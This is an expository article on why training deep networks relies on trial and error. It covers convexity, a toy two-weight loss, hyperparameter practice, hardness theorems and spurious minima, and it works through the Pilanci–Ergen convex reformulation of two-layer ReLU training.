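# Non-convexity and trial and error in training deep networks, and what theory offers in response

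## Background: convex problems, non-convex networks and the settings of a training run

Training a deep neural network is a problem in numerical optimisation. A computer adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the answers in the training data. For convex problems, a mature theory guarantees where an algorithm will end up, but the loss of a deep network is not convex, so those guarantees do not apply. Engineers train deep networks anyway, with step sizes, schedules and safeguards that they found mostly by trying things out. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a proper theory is on its way, but even they describe the current methods as discovered "largely through trial and error". Researchers disagree about whether non-convexity is the reason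 for this trial and error, and about what theory can offer in its place.

### A network, its loss and its gradient

A network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. The input, say the pixels of an image written as a list of numbers, passes through a series of layers. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write the standard layer as

x⁽ʲ⁾ = s(Wⱼ x⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + bⱼ).

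Here the matrix Wⱼ multiplies the output of the previous layer, the vector bⱼ shifts the result, and the activation s, a nonlinear function, is applied to each entry. Each entry of the layer's output is one neuron. A popular activation is the ReLU, s(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear activation, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix and shift. The entries of all the matrices and shift vectors together are the weights, w.

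The loss is an average over the n training examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where h(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference, such as the squared error.

The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of the loss's partial derivatives, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To lower the loss, gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, w ← w − η∇L(w), where the learning rate η scales the step. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output backwards, which takes about as much computation as evaluating the loss a few times.

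A full gradient means a pass through the whole training set, though, and that is a lot of work for one step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which Bottou and colleagues trace to the statisticians Robbins and Monro, uses a small random batch B of examples instead:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/|B|) Σ_{i∈B} ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ),

with ℓᵢ short for the penalty on example i. The batch gradient is right on average and noisy every time.

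Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps a running average m of each weight's gradients and a running average v of their squares. It updates the weight by w ← w − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where η is the learning rate, m̂ and v̂ are m and v corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ makes the steps roughly the same size for all weights, whether their gradients are large or small, and seldom much larger than η.

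### What convexity gives

A function f is convex if, for any two points x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

f((1−t)x + ty) ≤ (1−t)f(x) + tf(y).

The right-hand side is a chord, the straight line between two points of the graph. The graph of a convex function never rises above its chords.

It follows that every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose x* is a local minimum but the function is lower at some other point x. The chord from x* to x slopes downward, and the function lies on or below the chord, so there are points arbitrarily close to x* where the function is lower than at x*, which contradicts x* being a local minimum. An algorithm that has reached a local minimum of a convex function therefore doesn't need to search for a lower one elsewhere.

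Bottou and colleagues give the practical example of a program that sorts news stories by topic. It has one weight for each of the 47,152 words in its vocabulary, and its loss is a smooth convex function plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights, so any minimum a method finds is the best one. To choose λ, the strength of the penalty, engineers still have to solve the problem for several values and keep the one that does best on examples held back from training.

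Step sizes depend on the curvature of the loss, which second derivatives measure. The Hessian is the square matrix of these derivatives, with a row and a column for each weight. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the surface bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. A smooth function is convex exactly when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at any point. A point where the gradient is zero is a stationary point, and a stationary point with curvature of both signs is a saddle, which is a minimum along one direction and a maximum along another.

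The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Researchers have used the word for several quantities, but *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses it only for this one, and later work on step sizes, such as *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), follows this usage. The Hessian of a large network has more entries than any computer can hold, but software can multiply it by a vector without forming it. Ye estimates that each product takes roughly twelve times as much computation as one loss evaluation, and a series of these products is enough to find the largest eigenvalue.

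Sharpness matters because it limits the learning rate. On the parabola f(x) = ½cx², one step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηc. If η is larger than 2/c, that factor is below −1, and each step jumps across the minimum and lands further away. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1, so that the limit is 2/20 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.09, the size of the error in the steep direction is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. With 0.11 it is multiplied by 1.2 and the run diverges, although that rate would suit the shallow direction. The steep direction sets the limit for both, and at 0.09 the error in the shallow direction shrinks by only 9 per cent a step. Progress can therefore be slow even on a convex function such as this one.

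If a constant M bounds the magnitude of a smooth function's curvature everywhere, gradient descent with any fixed learning rate between 0 and 2/M drives the gradient to zero. Ye's version of this result does not assume convexity. A zero gradient marks a global minimum if the function is convex, but otherwise it may mark a poor local minimum or a saddle. Choosing the learning rate this way requires knowing M. In linear regression, M is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that the engineer can compute from the data before training. For other functions, Ye notes, M is often unknown and hard to estimate. A line search avoids the need to know M by shortening each trial step until the loss falls by enough. This requires extra loss evaluations and, for a non-convex function, still guarantees only a stationary point.

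### A non-convex loss with two weights

A very small network shows how convexity fails. Take one input, one hidden neuron without an activation, and one output, so that the network computes f(x) = b·a·x. Give it a single training example, input 1 with answer 1, and half the squared error as the penalty. The loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Theorists often work with functions of this size. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a function to reproduce a behaviour of deep networks in a setting simple enough for them to prove what happens.

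The loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but ½ at their midpoint, (0, 0). The graph rises above the chord between the two minima, so the loss is not convex.

The gradient has entries (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a, which both vanish at the midpoint, (0, 0). The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1. At (0, 0) the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −1, so the eigenvalues are +1 and −1 and the midpoint is a saddle. The loss falls in both directions along the line a = b, towards the two minima, and rises along a = −b.

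The result of gradient descent on this loss depends heavily on the starting point. From (2, 1) with a learning rate of η = 0.1, the gradient is (1, 2), so the first step goes to (1.9, 0.8) and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.14. Gradient descent never moves if it starts at the saddle (0, 0). From anywhere else on the line a = −b, small steps approach the saddle and stall there. From every other point, small steps reach a minimum. The sign of a + b at the start determines whether a and b are both positive or both negative at that minimum, because each step multiplies a + b by 1 − η(ab − 1), which is positive when η is small.

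No single learning rate is small enough to be safe from every starting point, because the diagonal entries a² and b² grow without limit and so no constant M holds over the whole plane. From (10, 10), the same rate of 0.1 moves both weights to −89 in one step, and the loss rises from about 4,900 to over 31 million.

Still, this non-convexity is mild. The minima are the two branches of the curve ab = 1, and the loss is zero everywhere on them, so there are no bad minima. As a function of the product c = ab, the loss is ½(c − 1)², which is convex. The minima do differ in sharpness, which is 2 at (1, 1) and increases along the curve away from that point.

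Real networks have the same feature on a much larger scale, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, and a product of two unknowns is not a convex function of them. Activations can also make the loss non-convex, even with only one weight. If the network is a single ReLU, max(0, w·x), with the same training example, the loss is ½(max(0, w) − 1)². This is zero at w = 1 and ½ for every negative w. Every negative w is therefore a local minimum but not a global one, and a run that starts there has zero gradient, so the weight never changes.

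The neurons in a hidden layer are also interchangeable, because swapping two of them along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, so a minimum typically comes with that many copies. Averaging two copies blends unrelated neurons and usually gives a worse network. If the loss were convex, the average would have to be at least as good as either copy. Ye describes optimisation problems in deep learning as "almost always non-convex".

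### The settings of a training run

Before a run begins, someone has to fix a number of things that the training itself will not adjust. The numerical ones go by the name of hyperparameters. A modern run involves at least these choices:

- Initialisation: the random draw of the starting weights, with a variance that the engineer picks.
- Learning rate: the factor η that sets the length of each step.
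- Warmup: a gradual rise of the learning rate at the start, which reduces instability in the first steps.
- Schedule: the rule for changing the learning rate over the run, usually with a cooldown at the end.
- Batch size: how many examples go into each gradient estimate. Larger batches cost more and are less noisy.
- Momentum: a running average of past gradients in place of the latest one, which often speeds up progress.
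- Weight decay: a slight shrinkage of the weights at every step, commonly W ← W − ηλW.
- Clipping: a cap on the length of the gradient, so that one odd batch cannot throw the weights far off.
- Normalisation: a rescaling of the signals inside the network, which keeps them from blowing up or dying out between layers.
- Residual connections: links that add a layer's input to its output and so give the gradient a direct path through a deep network.

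These choices interact. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) advises a higher learning rate and a longer warmup when the batch grows much larger. Momentum changes the maximum curvature at which a given learning rate η is stable. Cohen and colleagues show that on a quadratic bowl, classic momentum with parameter β raises the limit on sharpness from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, nearly doubling it when β = 0.9.

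*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a language model with 552 billion parameters in its backbone on 45 trillion tokens (small chunks of text or image). For most weight matrices, the company DeepSeek used Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each matrix update approximately orthogonal. The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps to 2.6×10⁻⁴, stayed there until 28 trillion tokens, fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value by 40 trillion, and then stayed constant. The batch size was 100.6 million tokens throughout, with momentum of 0.95 and weight decay of 0.1. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family, also had 2,000 warmup steps and a learning rate that fell to a tenth of its peak, but its batch size was 4.2 million tokens. The 2,000 warmup steps therefore covered 24 times as much data in the DeepSeek run.

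None of the ten items has one value that all teams accept, and some runs omit an item altogether. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a few months before V4.1, the batch started small and grew to 75.5 million tokens for one model and 94.4 million for another. *Olmo 3* uses a clipping threshold of 1.0, a common value. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) continually resets the threshold to the level that 95 per cent of the last thousand gradients stayed under. The Muon runs in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) use no clipping and, apart from one set of experiments, no warmup.

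The most systematic way to choose these numbers is a sweep, a set of runs that differ in one setting. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) swept the peak learning rate separately for each model size, data budget and optimiser, and kept the run with the lowest loss on held-out text. It fixed weight decay at 0.1 and clipping at 1.0 throughout, because sweeping every setting at once would take far too much compute. The difference in loss between the best settings can be tiny. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), the two best settings for one model had average losses of 2.4179 and 2.4185 over three random seeds, and the setting with the higher average had the lower loss on one of the seeds.

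Many settings are inherited from earlier work. *Byte Language Models* (2026) takes most of its values from nanochat, a public training codebase. For the constant ε in Adam, Kingma and Ba suggested 10⁻⁸ in 2014, the software library PyTorch adopted it as its default, and *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) keeps it, partly for that reason. *Byte Language Models* uses 10⁻¹⁰, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses 10⁻²⁰. Bottou and colleagues report that engineers usually choose the number and size of a network's layers by trial, comparing candidates on held-out data.

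Some of these methods have proofs, but the proofs tend to cover a different case from the one in use. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, remarks that the empirical success of optimisation methods "often precedes their theoretical understanding", and Adam is an example. Kingma and Ba's convergence theorem assumes convex losses and a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number. They wrote that the analysis does not apply to neural networks, but that Adam often beat other methods in their experiments, for which they had searched a dense grid of hyperparameters. The runs in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* use AdamW, a variant of Adam with a separate weight-decay step. They meet neither assumption, because the loss is not convex and the learning rate stays constant for 79 per cent of the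 steps. A heuristic is a training choice, such as the use of AdamW here, that people keep because it works in trials, without a guarantee for the case at hand.

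## The argument that non-convexity forces trial and error

Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, attribute the trial and error to the non-convexity of the training problem. They write that the success of a deep network therefore "relies on the use of non-convex optimization heuristics", and that finding good ones often takes costly experiments. In a non-convex problem, the initialisation, the batches and the step sizes all affect which model comes out. In a convex problem, a run that converges ends at a solution determined by the data and the model, and that solution is often unique. Step sizes still affect a convex solver's speed, and a step that is too long makes the solver diverge, as in the bowl with curvatures 20 and 1.

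Ergen and Pilanci also point out that an engineer can test whether a candidate solution to a convex problem is optimal. For the weights of a ReLU network, they know of no systematic test apart from their own convex version of the problem. If a run stops at a loss of 2.4, the engineer can't tell whether another learning rate would have reached 2.3 without trying it.

Ergen and Pilanci offer little argument for the link they assert between non-convexity and tuning, but optimisation theory and complexity theory give it considerable support.

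### What the guarantees cover

Suppose that no curvature of the loss exceeds M in magnitude. The loss can then rise above its tangent no faster than a parabola of curvature M, so for any step u

L(w + u) ≤ L(w) + ∇L(w)·u + (M/2)‖u‖².

Optimisation theorists call this the descent lemma. A gradient step has u = −η∇L(w), and substituting it gives

L(w − η∇L(w)) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − Mη/2)‖∇L(w)‖².

With η = 1/M, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2M). The loss can't fall for ever, though. If it starts at a height Δ above its lowest possible value, the drops over T steps add up to at most Δ, so at least one of the T gradients must satisfy

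‖∇L(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2MΔ/T.

About 2MΔ/ε² steps are therefore enough to find a point where the gradient has length at most ε. Halving ε quadruples this number.

Batch gradients add noise. If the noise has variance σ² and η is at most 1/M, the same calculation bounds the expected average of the squared gradients by

2Δ/(ηT) + Mησ².

A longer run shrinks only the first term. A smaller learning rate shrinks the second but enlarges the first. For a long run the best compromise is η = √(2Δ/(Mσ²T)), and the number of steps needed grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many steps. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved a guarantee of this kind for a randomised version of SGD. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that no method that uses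 only noisy gradients can improve on this rate in the worst case, because some smooth functions require on the order of 1/ε⁴ of them.

The formula for η would settle the learning rate if anyone knew M, Δ and σ before the run. Nobody does, so engineers sweep.

A more serious weakness is that these results bound the gradient and leave the loss open. For a convex function with its minimum at w*, the two go together, because

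L(w) − L(w*) ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ · ‖w − w*‖,

so a tiny gradient at a moderate distance from the minimum means a nearly optimal loss. For smooth convex functions there is also a direct guarantee on the loss. *Accelerated* gradient descent, a method due to Nesterov, comes within ε of the lowest value after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/√ε, and *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) notes that this rate is optimal. Without convexity the inequality fails, as it does at every negative weight of the single ReLU from the previous section, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not.

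All these rates are for the worst smooth function, and the loss of a real network may be much easier to optimise. It's also doubtful that bounded curvature is the property that matters. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) trained an image classifier and the language models BERT and GPT-2, and measured the quantities that convergence proofs rely on, such as how fast the gradient changes from one step to the next. None of the assumptions they tested, including bounds on the Hessian, reliably accounted for how well the optimisers performed. So the lack of a guarantee is a poor reason to expect a bad result. Showing that heuristics are unavoidable would require a proof that nothing better is possible.

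### Hardness in the worst case

In complexity theory, a problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

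In 1988, Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* proved that training is hard even for a very small network. Two hidden nodes read n binary inputs and feed one output node. Each node outputs +1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds the node's threshold and −1 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds classifies every training example correctly. Blum and Rivest proved this NP-complete by encoding a problem already known to be hard as a training set.

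The hard problem is Set-Splitting, which is to decide whether some items can be divided into two parts so that none of the given groups of items lies wholly within one part. For example, the items might be 1, 2 and 3, and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each item becomes a negative example with a single 1 in its own position (100, 010 and 001), and each group becomes a positive example with a 1 for every member (110 and 011). The input 000 is also a positive example. We assume for now that the output node is positive only when both hidden nodes are.

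A valid split, such as {1, 3} and {2}, yields working weights. The first hidden node has weights −1, 3 and −1 and a threshold of −½. It rejects 100 and 001, whose sums are −1, and accepts the three positive examples, whose sums are 0, 2 and 2. The second node, with weights 3, −1 and 3 and the same threshold, rejects 010 and accepts the three positive examples.

Working weights also yield a valid split. Each single-item example must be rejected by at least one hidden node, and the item goes in the part that belongs to that node. Suppose that a whole group ended up in the first part. The first node accepts 000, where the sum is zero, so its threshold is negative. It rejects every member of the group, so each member's weight is no higher than that negative threshold. The sum of those weights is then no higher either, so the node rejects the group's own example. But that example is positive and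 the node must accept it, so the split has to be valid. Six further examples on three extra inputs force the output node to behave as assumed. A fast training algorithm would therefore give a fast way to solve Set-Splitting, and with it every other problem in NP.

Gradient descent cannot train threshold nodes, because their output is flat except where it jumps. Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, extended the result to two ReLUs that feed a third. They took the problem of separating labelled points with two planes and turned it into a training set by adding two input dimensions and twelve examples. Deciding whether a perfect fit exists is again NP-hard. They also found an algorithm for this network that runs in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed, but Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*,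 proved that training two-layer ReLU networks in general is NP-hard even with a fixed number of inputs.

Training a single ReLU can also be hard. In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) proved that it is NP-hard to find the weights with the smallest squared error, or even to come within a large factor of that error. If a perfect fit exists, linear programming can find it for one ReLU, but finding it for a sum of two or more is still NP-hard. When the weights and data are bounded and an additive error of ε is allowed, their algorithm for k ReLUs takes time 2 to the power of a multiple of k⁵/ε², times a polynomial in the size of the data. For one ReLU, they proved that the 1/ε² in the exponent is unavoidable, assuming that dense subgraphs are hard to find even approximately, a hypothesis they introduced. The algorithm's running time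 is therefore polynomial when k and ε are fixed, but it grows exponentially as ε shrinks.

Some versions of the problem are probably harder than anything in NP. The class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains every problem that a computer can efficiently translate into asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that training is as hard as any problem in this class, but the proof used connection patterns designed to make training hard. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proved the same result for an ordinary fully connected layer of ReLUs with two inputs and two outputs. Some of the training sets in that paper contain only whole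 numbers, yet the network needs irrational weights to fit them perfectly.

Computers do not store irrational weights. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) limits the number of bits per weight and proves that training deep ReLU networks is then NP-complete. The additional hardness came from exact real arithmetic, but NP-hardness remains without it. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a design problem, finding the smallest sufficient number of neurons, is also NP-hard, and presents this result as a theoretical basis for choosing architectures by heuristics.

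The obvious objection is that nobody trains networks on data constructed to encode a hard puzzle. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out good heuristics. They give the example of the art gallery problem, which is to find the fewest guards who can watch every part of a building. It is ∃ℝ-complete, yet specialised programs solve it well in practice. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, call the worst-case results "clearly unrealistic" given how well deep learning works, but add that a good explanation must then identify what real tasks have that the worst cases lack.

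The hardness of training also depends largely on requiring one particular network. With more hidden neurons than training examples, a perfect fit always exists unless two examples contradict each other, and Boob and colleagues gave a fast randomised algorithm for training a network with one first-layer neuron per example. A language model with 552 billion parameters and 45 trillion tokens of training data is far from meeting that condition. Blum and Rivest proved that training is NP-complete for a variant of their network whose output node computes an exclusive-or. But they noticed that a single threshold node can fit any data that this variant can fit, if the node's inputs include the products of all pairs of the original inputs, and linear programming trains that node in polynomial time.

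Hardness theorems give a reason to expect heuristics, but the reason isn't specifically non-convexity. The theorems apply to the task, whatever method someone uses to solve it, so a convex version of the same task is hard too. Ergen and Pilanci accept this. The time needed to solve their convex program grows exponentially with the input dimension when the data have full rank, and they note that no method can avoid this unless P = NP, even with two neurons. Some non-convex losses are also easy to minimize. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) point out in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* that fitting a fully connected network with two layers and no activations amounts to a standard form of regression with an explicit solution, although its loss multiplies weights together just as ½(ab − 1)² does.

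### Bad minima in small networks

Local minima that are not global are a more direct consequence of non-convexity. It is easy to construct a dataset that gives a single neuron many of them. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) looked for them on data that was not designed to produce them. They trained a "student" network of n ReLUs to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network, the sum of k ReLUs with perpendicular weight vectors of length one. The inputs followed a standard normal distribution, and the loss was an exact average over that distribution, so a shortage of data could not cause any minima they found. A perfect student exists whenever n is at least k.

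For each pair of sizes up to 20, they ran gradient descent 1,000 times from random starting points, with a learning rate of 0.1, until the gradient was nearly zero. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a bad minimum.

| Neurons in the teacher | Student of the same size | Student with one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
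| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

Safran and Shamir found that only three runs in a thousand got stuck when each network had six neurons, but 94 per cent did when each had twenty. With two or more extra neurons, they found no bad minima.

A run that stops with a tiny gradient might still be on a plateau, so they proved that there were minima near the stopping points. At each one they computed an upper bound on the gradient, a positive lower bound on the smallest curvature, and a limit on how fast the curvature can change nearby. Together these bounds imply that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at its centre. The lowest point inside the sphere is therefore a local minimum, and its loss is too far above zero for it to be global. They did the decisive calculations in exact arithmetic to exclude rounding errors. The resulting theorem shows that bad minima exist for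 every k from 6 to 20 when the student is the same size as the teacher, and for most of these sizes when the student has one extra neuron. In high input dimensions, the result extends to nearly all teachers with random weights.

In the bad minimum for k = 6, five student neurons each nearly match one teacher neuron, and the sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) later found the same pattern more generally for high-dimensional inputs. The minima fall into families according to how many student neurons point the wrong way, and each family has its own loss.

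For k = 20, the stuck runs missed the global minimum but still learned most of the task. Their average loss was 0.033, about 1 per cent of the roughly 3.4 that a constant guess equal to the teacher's mean output would give.

These networks are also tiny, and the bad minima disappear with two extra neurons, which suggests that large networks may not have the problem. But extra width doesn't remove bad minima for every teacher. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with two inputs and three neurons for which a bad minimum exists at every student width from three upwards. Language models generated the proofs, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certified them. The theorem establishes that the minimum exists, but not how often gradient descent reaches it.

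Zimmermann and colleagues then added a skip connection, a trainable linear link from the input straight to the output. With this connection, no bad minimum with non-negative output weights remains if the teacher's output weights are positive, its weight vectors lie in one plane, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. This is good evidence for part of Ergen and Pilanci's claim. The skip connection is related to the residual connections that engineers adopted because they made training easier, and here it removes bad minima, which a convex loss cannot have.

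Most of these results concern the average loss over all possible inputs, but real training uses a finite sample. The difference can matter, at least outside neural networks. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026) proved in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* that, for a signal-recovery problem called robust phase retrieval, the sample loss can have bad minima when the average loss has none.

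A loss can also be hard to minimise even if it has no bad minima. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, models that combine their inputs by repeated multiplication along the branches of a tree. They proved, and checked in Lean, that if the model can represent the target exactly, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is global. These models can represent parity, meaning whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. But gradient descent cannot learn parity in polynomial time, under standard assumptions about how the algorithm uses its data. They attribute the difficulty to extremely flat saddles. With 100 input bits, the loss around a half-learned solution can fall no faster than about the 50th power of the distance moved.

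## Rewriting the training of a two-layer network as a convex problem

With weight decay, the loss with two weights from the background section has an exact convex counterpart. The training problem is then to minimise

½(ab − 1)² + (β/2)(a² + b²),

where β sets the strength of the weight decay. This is still not convex for small β. With β = 0.1 there are two minima, near (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95), and a saddle between them at (0, 0).

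The network's output depends on the weights only through their product, p = ab. For a given product, the penalty is smallest when a and b have the same size, because a² + b² is never less than 2|ab| and equals it when |a| = |b|. The smallest possible penalty is therefore β|p|, and the whole problem has the same optimal value as minimising

½(p − 1)² + β|p|.

This is a parabola plus an absolute value, and both are convex. For β = 0.1 and positive p, the slope is p − 1 + 0.1, which is zero at p = 0.9. The optimal value is 0.005 + 0.09 = 0.095. Splitting the product evenly recovers the weights, with a = b = √0.9 ≈ 0.949 or both negative. The two minima now correspond to the single point p = 0.9, and the saddle corresponds to p = 0. Descent cannot stall at p = 0 because the loss falls to the right with slope −0.9.

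Because the absolute value has a kink at zero, the minimum is exactly at p = 0 if β is 1 or more. A squared penalty would shrink p but never make it exactly zero.

A convex reformulation of a non-convex training problem is a convex problem that has the same optimal value and whose solution yields the optimal weights. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) proved that the training problem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer also has a convex reformulation. The proof starts with the same step as the example above, but it also has to handle the ReLU.

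### From neurons to activation patterns

Let the network have m hidden neurons. Neuron j has a vector of input weights uⱼ and a single output weight αⱼ, and there are no biases. The n training examples are the rows of a matrix X, their answers form the vector y, and (·)₊ applies the ReLU to every entry of a vector. Training minimises

½‖Σⱼ (Xuⱼ)₊αⱼ − y‖² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²).

Multiplying uⱼ by a positive number and dividing αⱼ by the same number leaves the output unchanged, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output equally. As with a and b, the penalty is smallest when ‖uⱼ‖ equals |αⱼ|, and the neuron's penalty is then β‖uⱼ‖|αⱼ|. We can therefore limit every uⱼ to length 1 and let αⱼ absorb the scale, so the penalty becomes β Σⱼ|αⱼ|. Statisticians call a sum of absolute values an ℓ1 penalty, and least squares with such a penalty the Lasso. Because the absolute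 value has a kink at zero, many of the αⱼ end up exactly zero. Ergen and Pilanci point out that the next step would fail without this rescaling, because the dual of the original form has a different optimal value.

The dual of a minimisation problem is a maximisation problem whose value can never exceed the minimum. For well-behaved convex problems the two values are equal. With the uⱼ held fixed, the Lasso is convex in the output weights, and its dual is to maximise

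y·r − ½‖r‖² subject to |r·(Xuⱼ)₊| ≤ β for every neuron j.

The vector r has one entry per training example. At the optimum it equals the residual, which is the answers minus the network's outputs. The constraint limits how closely any neuron's outputs can line up with the residual. If a neuron exceeded the limit, a change in its output weight would reduce the squared error by more than it added to the penalty.

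Training also chooses the uⱼ, however. Pilanci and Ergen swap the order of the minimisation over the uⱼ and the maximisation over r. The swap can only lower the value, and it leaves the problem of maximising

y·r − ½‖r‖² subject to |r·(Xu)₊| ≤ β for every vector u of length at most 1.

In the example with two weights, the constraint is |r| ≤ 0.1. The best choice is r = 0.1, which equals the residual 1 − 0.9, and the value is 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095, the same as before the swap. Pilanci and Ergen prove that the swap leaves the optimal value unchanged in general if the network is wide enough.

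The new problem is convex and has only n unknowns, but it has infinitely many constraints, one for every possible neuron. Grouping neurons by activation pattern makes the number finite. A neuron's activation pattern records which training examples switch it on. Written as a diagonal matrix D, the pattern has a 1 for each example that switches the neuron on and a 0 for each that doesn't. For every weight vector u with this pattern, (Xu)₊ = DXu, which is linear in u. These vectors fill the cone (2D − I)Xu ≥ 0, a region with flat sides that meet at the origin. For each example x, the inequality requires x·u to be at least zero if D has a 1 there and at most zero otherwise. A finite dataset has finitely many patterns, D₁, …, D_P.

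Inside one cone, the largest value of r·(Xu)₊ is the maximum of a linear function over a convex set. Replacing this small problem by its own dual turns infinitely many constraints into one: the limit holds throughout cone i exactly when some vector sᵢ without negative entries satisfies

‖Xᵀ(Dᵢr + (2Dᵢ − I)sᵢ)‖ ≤ β.

Doing the same for −r gives 2P constraints in all. Setting r and every sᵢ to zero satisfies them with room to spare, which is the standard condition for a convex problem and its dual to have equal values. Pilanci and Ergen therefore take the dual once more and arrive at a problem about networks again. It is to minimise

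½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xwᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, P.

The vector vᵢ represents neurons with pattern i and a positive output weight, and wᵢ represents those with a negative one. The error is the square of a linear function, lengths are convex, and the constraints are linear, so the problem is convex. The ReLU no longer appears because the matrices Dᵢ depend only on the data and stay fixed during the optimisation. The penalty is a sum of lengths rather than squared lengths, known as the group Lasso, and it tends to set whole vectors to exactly zero, as β|p| did for a single number.

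Each non-zero vector gives one neuron:

- vᵢ becomes a neuron with u = vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and α = √‖vᵢ‖.
- wᵢ becomes a neuron with u = wᵢ/√‖wᵢ‖ and α = −√‖wᵢ‖.

This is the same even split as that of p = 0.9 into √0.9 and √0.9. Let m* be the smallest number of non-zero vectors in any optimal solution. Pilanci and Ergen prove that for every network with m ≥ m* neurons, the convex program and the original training problem have the same optimal value, and the neurons above, with any spare ones set to zero, give optimal weights. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) shows that m* is at most n + 1. For a network with fewer than m* neurons, the program gives only a lower bound on the loss.

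The same proof works for any convex penalty on the outputs in place of the squared error. Ergen and Pilanci also extend it to other piecewise linear activations, such as the absolute value.

### Where the non-convexity goes

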